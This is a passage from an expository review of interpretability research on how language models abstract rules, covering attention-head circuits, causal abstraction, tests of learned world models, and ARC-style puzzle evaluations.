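output = sum of (weight on token j) × vⱼ

If three tokens have match scores of 4, 0 and 0, their weights are 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, so the head copies almost entirely from the first token. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) explains that queries and keys determine which tokens the head copies from, while values determine what it copies.

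Some heads, called induction heads, continue literal repetitions. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, an induction head finds the earlier "Aunt" and copies the word that came after it. Such copying doesn't help with the random words, because neither "ks" nor "ixe" has appeared before.

### From words to variables and back

Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of head solve the task in turn.

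Symbol abstraction heads, the first kind, are in the early layers. When the model processes the second "ptest", its query matches the key of the first "ptest". The value that the head copies contains only the first word's position in the example, not the word itself. This gives the third word the label A, meaning "same as the first". The same thing happens with "iac". Under the ABB rule, the third word would match the second, and its label would be B.

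Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, work at the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the missing word. They attend to the third word of each finished example and copy its label. Both labels are A, so the model predicts that the missing word will also have the label A, but it has not yet determined which word that is.

In the later layers, retrieval heads use the predicted label as a query. The query matches the key at "ks", the A of the unfinished example. This time the value is the word itself, so the model outputs "ks".

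The label works as a pointer that indicates where the answer is without containing it. The words stay at their own positions, so the model can leave them out of the rule without losing them. For retrieval to work, the model must also have attached the label A to "ks". Yang and colleagues assume that it does this by adding a representation of the label to that token's list, as earlier work on language models suggests.

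### Swapping activity between prompts

To find these heads, Yang and colleagues ran the model on one prompt, saved one head's output, and substituted it for the same head's output on another prompt. This method is called patching. The choice of prompts determines what researchers can learn from a patch.

To find heads that carry labels, they paired the ABA prompt above with an ABB prompt made from the same words: "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest", "ixe ks". The answer to both is "ks", but it is an A in the first prompt and a B in the second. If a head carries the word itself, patching it from the second prompt into the first should change nothing, since the word is the same in both. Patching a head that carries the label should change the model's answer to "ixe", the B in the first prompt.

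To find heads that carry words, the researchers kept the ABA rule and swapped only the last two words, so the answer changed from "ks" to "ixe" but was still an A. This time, patching should affect the heads that carry words and not the ones that carry labels.

The score for a patch is the change in the model's preference between the two words, measured in logits. If the logits for "ks" and "ixe" are 10 and 6 before the patch, and 8 and 9 after it, the patch's score is (9 − 8) − (6 − 10) = 5. Yang and colleagues kept only the heads whose scores were too high to plausibly occur by chance among all 5,120 heads.

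The heads appeared in the predicted order and at the predicted positions. Labels mattered first in early layers, at the third word of each example, and then in middle layers, at the end of the prompt. Words mattered in later layers, also at the end of the prompt. The heads also attended mostly to the positions that the proposal predicts.

The researchers then switched off heads, starting with the highest-scoring ones. For all three kinds, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. When they instead started with the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to switch off almost every head in the model to get the same effect.

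### How much of the word is left in the label

If the labels were completely abstract, a head that carries them would produce the same output for every A, whatever word it stood for. Yang and colleagues measured how similar each kind of head's outputs were across prompts. They correlated these similarities with two idealised patterns, one in which only the label matters and one in which only the word matters.

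| Output of | Correlation with label pattern | Correlation with word pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction heads | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval heads | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The first two kinds mostly follow the label, but some trace of the word remains, especially in the symbol abstraction heads. This trace doesn't stop a linear probe from reading the label. A probe trained on prompts made from one set of words and tested on prompts with entirely different words was right 98.6 per cent of the time for symbol abstraction heads and 98.1 per cent for symbolic induction heads. So the model keeps label and word separate more than it merges the different words into one representation. As with the monkeys, the abstraction was weaker on errors, where the correlation with the label pattern fell from 0.52 to 0.47 in symbol abstraction heads and from 0.63 to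 0.49 in symbolic induction heads.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) tested whether the later layers can also use the label across words by patching from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one example that had the same rule but no words in common. In Llama-3.1 8B, patching the symbolic induction heads brought accuracy on the ABA rule to 83 per cent, the same as when the prompts shared words. In Gemma 2-2B, the improvement with different words was only 69 per cent as large as with shared words, and in Qwen 3-4B only 52 per cent. The labels in these two smaller models therefore seem to be partly tied to the words.

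### What the examples contribute

Wessel also asked whether the model builds this mechanism from the examples or already has it. Gemma 2-2B is useful for testing this because it learns the rule slowly, with accuracy on ABA prompts rising from 17 per cent with one example to 99 per cent with ten. The same heads were already active with one example, and their effects grew by up to eight times as examples were added. The table shows the model's accuracy on the ABA rule after patching in activity from prompts with ten examples.

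| Heads patched | Prompt with one example | Prompt with no examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 1% |
| Retrieval only | 67% | 18% |
| All available kinds | 88% | 56% |

Wessel patched only the other two kinds of head, 16 heads out of 208, because a prompt with no examples has no third word for symbol abstraction heads to label. Given the same two-word prompt, the model then tended to produce the first word after a patch from ABA examples and the second after a patch from ABB examples. Patching random heads had almost no effect.

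A single fixed list of numbers, called a function vector, can largely replace the second stage, the symbolic induction heads, but not the third, the retrieval heads. Wessel computed function vectors by averaging the outputs of the important heads over many ten-example prompts with the same rule, which should cancel out most of what is specific to particular words. Adding the ABA vector, at 25 times its normal strength, to prompts with no examples raised accuracy from 1 to 86 per cent. Accuracy reached only 13 per cent with the retrieval heads switched off, but still reached 65 per cent with the symbolic induction heads switched off. For the ABB rule, switching off the symbolic induction heads made no difference. Yang and colleagues had already found that the heads that matter most for function vectors are nearly the same as the symbolic induction heads (correlation 0.86) and mostly different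 from ordinary induction heads (0.11).

These results suggest that the examples strengthen a mechanism the model already learned during training. This fits *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025), which reports that even a two-layer model trained on abstract templates learns a mechanism for applying them.

### Other models and harder tasks

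Yang and colleagues looked for the three stages in 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. All the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models were nearly perfect when given ten examples, and all had the three kinds of head in the expected order. The four older GPT-2 models did poorly and had no clear set of symbol abstraction heads. This links the mechanism with the ability, but GPT-2 also differs in many other ways, including size and training data.

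They also tried two harder tasks on Llama-3.1 70B. In one, the model had to replace either the last letter of a string with the next letter in the alphabet (i j k becomes i j l) or the first letter with the previous one (j k l becomes i k l). It succeeded on 99 per cent of the first kind and 82 per cent of the second. In the other, it had to complete pairs of synonyms ("lazy : idle") or antonyms ("energetic : idle"). It preferred the right word to one alternative in 77 per cent of the synonym problems and 88 per cent of the antonym problems.

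The three stages appeared in the same order in both tasks, but not always in the same heads. The table shows how closely the heads' scores for the two rules in each task matched.

| Heads | ABA and ABB | Letters forward and back | Synonyms and antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.54 | 0.57 | −0.63 |
| Retrieval | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

The symbolic induction heads that mattered most for synonyms tended to matter least for antonyms, and correlations between tasks were also low, at most 0.43. If one general mechanism handled every relation, all these correlations should be high. The letter task also requires more than copying, because the model must work out that l follows k. It seems to retrieve the letter first and then change it in layers of ordinary neurons. The evidence is therefore better for a shared sequence of steps than for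 shared parts.

More recent work has broadened the range of models tested more than it has increased the difficulty of the tasks. Wessel found the three stages in Qwen 3-4B, a model from a newer family, and a similar growth as examples were added in letter-string tasks, but did not establish whether either result holds for more complex reasoning. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies a different task, in which models of three to four billion parameters label short sentences after seeing up to twelve examples. It finds that retrieval still depends on the same heads after the further training that turns a base model into a product. This is encouraging for work on base models, but the study does not cover following instructions, writing long answers or choosing among many labels.

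### Comparing a network with an algorithm

The three stages amount to a claim that a short algorithm describes what the network does. Causal abstraction is a precise version of this kind of claim. An algorithm correctly describes a network if matching interventions on the two give matching results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as

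τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network and ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm. The map τ translates the network's activity into values of the algorithm's variables. The equation has to hold for every intervention in a chosen set.

Their example is a small handmade network that compares numbers. One unit outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and another outputs ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The two outputs are equal only when x₁ and x₂ are equal, so τ can translate the pair of units into one variable whose value is "same" or "different". This variable leaves out how far apart the numbers are because the algorithm doesn't need that information.

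For the random words, we can write the algorithm in two steps:

1. V is A if the examples follow ABA, and B if they follow ABB.
2. The answer is the first word of the unfinished example if V is A, and the second if V is B.

To test it, we choose a part of the network that might hold V, such as the outputs of the symbolic induction heads. We run the network on the ABA prompt ending in "ks ixe", but replace that part's activity with its activity from an ABB prompt that ends in "fol brin", whose answer is "brin". This is an interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it would have for another input. The same change in the algorithm sets V to B and changes the answer to "ixe", while the network's answer depends on what the replaced part holds.

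| What the replaced part holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| The label V | ixe |
| The answer word | brin |
| Nothing that affects the answer | ks |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. The patching scores from Yang and colleagues measure something else, which is how far a head shifts the model's preference. One of Wessel's experiments is closer to interchange intervention accuracy. In Llama-3.1 8B, patching only the symbolic induction heads into prompts with different words and no examples produced the right answer 36 per cent of the time for ABA and 37 per cent for ABB. These heads carry information about V, but patching them alone is often not enough to determine the answer.

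Interventions can also distinguish networks that ordinary testing cannot. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) finds that accuracy on new images of the usual kind does not show which properties of the images a network relies on. Even with interventions, an algorithm that fits 80 per cent of swaps overall might fit some kinds of input perfectly and others not at all, so *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) searches for groups of inputs within which every swap works.

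### Finding the variable in the network

A variable often has no units of its own. In the earlier example of two units that output s + c and s − c, a red square gives (2, 0) and a blue circle gives (−2, 0). Replacing the red square's first output with the blue circle's gives (−2, 0), which changes the colour as well as the shape. To change only the shape, we can rotate the axes so that one follows shape and the other colour, swap in the blue circle's shape value and rotate back. This gives (0, −2), which is a red circle.

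A method called distributed alignment search looks for such rotations automatically. *Arithmetic in the Wild* describes it as keeping the network's weights fixed and training the rotation until swaps give the answers the algorithm predicts. Geiger and colleagues describe its use on a network that takes two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs match, meaning that the objects are the same in both pairs or different in both. The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. No set of individual units lined up with these steps, but a rotation revealed them.

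### When the translation solves the task

Causal abstraction does not require the translation to be a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any reversible translation is allowed, every algorithm that solves a task fits every network that solves the same task. Their theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer gives each input a different representation and can lead to every possible answer, and that the network has enough parts in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

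The first part of the reasoning resembles the objection to using a powerful classifier as a probe. If every input has its own representation, a complicated enough translation can identify the input and compute the algorithm's variables from it. It can then map each combination of swapped values to activity that makes the network give the required answer. The match is then perfect even if the network doesn't compute those variables itself.

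Sutter and colleagues also tested whether this happens in practice by training flexible translations built from small reversible networks. On the task of comparing pairs, rotations fitted the later layers of a trained network poorly, while flexible translations fitted every layer almost perfectly. With the most flexible translation, swaps gave the predicted answer more than 80 per cent of the time even in a network with random weights.

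The researchers found the same problem in Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The two smallest models never learned to do this, but flexible translations still aligned them with an algorithm that does. For models with random weights, the alignment was perfect at every size. Not every algorithm fitted in practice. On the comparison task, alignment with an algorithm that copied the first object stayed at about 50 per cent, which the researchers attribute to the limited capacity of their translations.

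One reply is to restrict the translations, for example to rotations. For the 410-million-parameter model, rotations fitted well only after the model had learned the task, so how well they fitted reflected the model's real ability much more closely. Geiger and colleagues note that much research on language models already assumes linear representations, and in 2025 they knew of no causal variable in a pretrained language model that needed a non-linear one. However, small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use non-linear representations, so the restriction could miss a real variable. Sutter and colleagues also found that rotations sometimes gave higher accuracy than the model itself, which suggests that even a rotation can learn part of the task.

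Another reply is to test the translation on inputs unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible translation on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that one learned from some inputs will work on others. Sutter and colleagues suggest that this kind of generalisation should be central to deciding whether an algorithm describes a network.

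The evidence for the three stages holds up fairly well against this objection. Yang et al. and Wessel patched in the heads' outputs unchanged, without a trained translation that could solve the task. The probe for labels was linear and worked on new words.

A always refers to the first word of an example and B to the second, so "find the A" and "copy the first word" predict the same answer after every swap. Interventions on this task therefore cannot show whether the model represents a variable or only a position in a list. Yang and colleagues looked at longer patterns, such as AABA and ABCB, to find out how the symbolic induction heads locate the right word. The heads' queries and keys correlated more strongly with a word's position in the example (0.63 and 0.73) than with the label of the word before it (0.33 and 0.29).

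## Systems that answer correctly without the intended abstraction

As in the task with random words, two rules can give the same answer in every familiar case but may still disagree on a new one. Johannes Kepler found in the 1600s that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton's law of gravity predicts the same orbits, but also explains them and applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained to predict orbits learns anything like Newton's law.

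### Orbits without gravity

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each. They recorded the planets' positions every week or every six months, which gave 20 billion tokens of training data. They divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position.

The transformer's predictions of planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to reach here because planets move only a little between observations, so repeating the last position would give at least 0.998. But the transformer's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that method's one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

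Newton's law gives the force between a star and a planet as

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict this force, giving it the right answer for 1 per cent of the positions in our own solar system. Its predictions for the rest were poor.

The researchers then tried 10,000 simulated systems. A planet's own mass barely affects its orbit, so nobody could work out the force from positions alone. The training data therefore included two known forces from each test system, which left only the distance to account for. To find the law that the network's predictions followed, the researchers ran symbolic regression (a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers) on five random samples of the predictions.

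| | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45)/(1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Suppose a planet is three times as far from its star at the farthest point of its orbit as at the nearest. By Newton's law, the force is nine times as strong at the nearest point. Three of the five formulas don't contain the distance, so they give the same force all the way round the orbit.

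Symbolic regression always returns some formula, even for predictions with no pattern, so the table shows that the network doesn't follow Newton's law, but not that it contains five laws of its own. As a control, the researchers gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and it predicted each force from the two most similar labelled cases. This method recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the labelled examples were enough for a learner that started with the right way to compare situations.

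### Different routes to the same corner

An earlier paper by Vafa and four colleagues, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), tested the same kind of knowledge with street maps. The researchers trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The turns available to a taxi depend only on which corner it has reached, so a model that knows the map should treat all routes to the same corner as interchangeable.

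The paper measures compression and distinction. Compression is whether the model merges two histories that lead to the same place, by allowing the same continuations after both. Distinction is whether it separates two histories that lead to different places, by allowing some continuations after one but not the other.

On a map with eight corners, A, B, C and D run west to east along the bottom, and E, F, G and H run along the top, directly above them. Streets join all neighbouring corners, and every journey starts at A. The routes "east" and "north, east, south" both lead to B. If a model allows "east, east" after one of these routes but not after the other, it fails on compression.

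The routes "east" and "east, east" lead to different corners, B and C.

| Continuation | From B | From C |
|---|---|---|
| North | possible | possible |
| East | possible | possible |
| West | possible | possible |
| East, east | possible | impossible |
| West, west | impossible | possible |

A model that treats B and C as one place still lists the right next turns at both. The error appears only when we look two turns ahead. Something similar happened in Manhattan. One model, trained on random walks through the streets, scored 100 per cent on compression when the test looked one turn ahead, but 50 per cent when it used longer continuations. (The underlying idea is close to bisimulation, with possible continuations in place of rewards.)

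The study also tested transformers trained on the board game Othello. By its measures, a model trained on synthetic games had recovered the structure of the game, while one trained on championship games had not. The researchers then replaced some of each model's moves with other legal moves. The model trained on synthetic games still produced near-perfect games, but the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Champions avoid most bad moves, so their games may include too few of the positions that follow bad moves.

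### What a model learns from a hundred examples

These measures test a model on the task it was trained on. Vafa and colleagues' later method, the inductive bias probe, tests how a model learns something new. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extend a few examples to new cases in one way rather than another. The probe can be applied to a game with a known set of states, such as the positions on a board.

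1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Pick 100 sequences of moves and label each one according to the state it leads to.
3. Train a copy of the model further on these 100 examples.
4. Record its predictions for other sequences.
5. Repeat this 100 times with new labels, starting from the original model each time.

On the street map, B might get the label 1 and C the label 0. If the model learns that "east" has the label 1, it should give "north, east, south" the same label, because both lead to B. The score for respecting states (R-IB) measures how often the copies give matching predictions for sequences that lead to the same state. The score for distinguishing states (D-IB) measures how often their predictions differ when the states differ. Both are scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. A model needs to score well on both, because one that gives every sequence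 the same label has a perfect R-IB.

The researchers tried this on Othello and on a line of five positions, where each move goes left, goes right or stays put. The table compares transformers with an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network. "Pretrained" models had first learned to predict moves, and nearly all their predicted moves were legal.

| Model | Line: R-IB | Line: D-IB | Othello: R-IB | Othello: D-IB |
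|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, not pretrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

In Othello, pretraining left the transformer's R-IB almost unchanged and lowered its D-IB. Yet it raised the transformer's accuracy at predicting which player had more pieces on the board from 75.4 to 95.6 per cent. So the transformer had learned something about the board during pretraining that the probe does not detect. Vafa and colleagues report that models with better probe scores generally did better on new tasks, but the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 and came from only a few models.

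The models tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, like B and C. For the pretrained transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for other pairs. All five kinds of network tested showed this gap. When the researchers trained models to draw the board, the drawing was often wrong but still allowed exactly the right moves. These models had formed an abstraction that suits predicting the next move but blurs differences that other tasks depend on.

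For orbits, the researchers replaced the random labels with random functions of the planets' true masses, positions and velocities. The orbit model often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

### Ellipses instead of forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this failure to the 7,000 bins, each of which starts with a random representation. The model therefore has to learn from data which bins are close together. The researchers found that a linear probe of the trained orbit model could recover the bins' coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Without precise coordinates, the model can't accurately calculate a planet's distance from the star.

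They trained new transformers that received the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the past positions during training because small errors otherwise built up until the predicted planet crashed into its star or flew away. They then varied how many past positions the model could see and used linear probes to look for forces and for the dimensions of the ellipse.

| Positions the model can see | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
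|---|---|---|
| Last 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| Last 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

With 100 positions, a model can fit an ellipse and continue along it. Two positions give only the planet's location and velocity, so the model has to work out how the velocity is about to change, which depends on the force. The models given 100 positions also predicted orbits more accurately. Nothing in the training task favoured Newton's law over Kepler's ellipses, and the researchers got models to compute forces only by withholding most of the earlier positions.

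This makes it seem more likely that the original model had learned an abstraction unsuited to the new task than that it had learned none. But Liu and colleagues' test was easier, because every star had the same mass and the force therefore depended only on the planet's position. Their probe also shows only that the force can be read from the model. They did not repeat Vafa and colleagues' test of whether the model could use the force to learn from a few examples.

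### Puzzles with an unstated rule

Another way to find out which rule a system used is to ask the system to state it. In 2019, François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler collection built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside".

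In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models the 480 ConceptARC tasks and asked for both the new grid and the rule. The study came from the group of Melanie Mitchell, who had helped create ConceptARC. The models received the grids either as text, with a number for each colour, or as images. The researchers sorted the models' rules into three groups: intended rules, unintended rules that fit the examples, and rules that didn't fit them.

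In one task, colours are coded as arbitrary numbers, and the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed taking the values that occur least often and returning the second smallest. Both rules give 5 for the row 2, 5, 8, but for 2, 9, 8 the intended rule gives 9 and Claude's gives 8. Claude's rule is a shortcut, much like an image classifier's reliance on texture, because it depends on the size of the numbers, which should be irrelevant.

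The table gives results in per cent for models with a medium reasoning budget and access to Python. The last column is the share of correct answers that came with an unintended or wrong rule. The models' figures in that column are for text inputs, whereas people saw only images.

| | Right answers, text | Right answers, images | Intended rule, images | Right answer, other rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
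| o3 | 75.6 | 29.2 | 40.0 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 5.8 | 23.5 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 6.9 | 14.4 | 19 |
| People | not tested | 73.0 | not known | 7 |

Scoring only the answers overestimates the models' ability to abstract when puzzles are given as text and underestimates it when they are given as images. With text, o3 gave slightly more correct answers than people, but over a quarter of its correct answers came with a rule the puzzle's designers did not intend. With images, all three models found the intended rule more often than they produced the correct grid, partly because they often misjudged the grid's size.

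The comparison with people is less certain than the table suggests. The researchers could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules people gave with right answers. If all of those were shortcuts, the human share would be about 26 per cent, close to o3's. Nobody recorded people's rules for wrong answers. People might also use number shortcuts if they saw rows of digits instead of colours, but nobody has tested this.

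A stated rule may also differ from the one that produced the answer. Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90 per cent of the cases they checked, including wrong answers. This is some evidence that the models used the rules they stated, but several rules can produce the same grid, so a model could still use one rule and state another. The stated rules also varied when each model attempted the same 48 tasks three times, falling into the same group all three times for only 54 to 56 per cent of the tasks.

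### More tests of the same rule

A model that has the intended rule should get every grid in a task right. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new tasks, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best open model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5 per cent of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of tasks but all ten in only 23 per cent, so in 70 per cent of tasks it solved some grids but not all. This could mean that it had a partly correct rule or that it made mistakes in applying the right one, since one wrong cell makes a grid wrong.

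Three examples leave room for shortcuts, which is part of the difficulty. Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on the examples. It solved all ten test grids in 2 per cent of tasks when given three examples per task, and in 58 per cent when given 24. More examples give a learner more chances to see which details can change without affecting the rule.

The researchers also examined Qwen3.5-27B's internal representations. They tested whether a task's representation was more similar to that of another task needing the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than to that of a task needing a different operation. In a middle layer, it was more similar 73.4 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent, and 71.6 per cent of the time for tasks that looked alike. Grouping tasks by the benchmark's own concepts gave a weaker result of 64.5 per cent. The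 model seems to represent something general about the tasks, but this matches the designers' categories only loosely. The researchers did not test whether changing these representations would also change the model's answers.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, could use a rule in five ways. Each model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five examples followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and find a possible input for a given output grid. On 400 puzzles from the original ARC, the models produced the right grid for 63 to 89 per cent but passed all five tests for only 21 to 58 per cent. On 50 new puzzles, they passed all five for 1 to 8 per cent.

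Some of this drop occurs because the model must pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would pass all five only 59 per cent of the time. To separate unreliability from a narrow grasp of the rule, the researchers took 20 puzzles for which GPT-5.4 had already passed all five tests. It failed at least once in 25.5 per cent of trials with five different tests, and in 20.2 per cent of trials that repeated a single test five times. Varying the tests exposed some extra failures, but most would have appeared through repetition alone.

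The models also contradicted themselves. When a model had written a correct program but failed another test on the same puzzle, its failed answer agreed with its own program only 21 per cent of the time. However, each test took place in a separate conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again and may have found a different one, rather than ignored the one it had. The researchers checked only that the new puzzles were solvable and did not give people all five tests, so it is also unclear how people would do.

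### Scores near the ceiling

Scores for answers alone have since risen close to the maximum. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder collection of the same kind of puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best system in this year's competition scored 91.25 per cent on hidden puzzles, up from 24.03 per cent for last year's winner. ARC-AGI-3 consists of interactive games in which the player must discover both the rules and the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on it with a special set-up.

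A model's score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes a game to the model and manages what it remembers. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with the benchmark's own harness and 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled its score when it could keep its earlier reasoning and compact long histories, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with the new settings. A low score can therefore mean that the test failed to bring out an ability the model already had.

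A high score doesn't identify the rule a system used. The studies that checked rules, by Mitchell's group and by Mondorf and colleagues, used models older than GPT-6, so their failure rates may not apply to today's best systems. Some of the new systems would be easier to check because they write their rules as programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that write and test a program for each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and a system that scored 87.22 per cent on the public leaderboard this way. A researcher can read such a program or run it on grids with different colours. A program that returned the second-smallest number would pass every example in which that number was in the middle, but fail once a researcher changed the colours.
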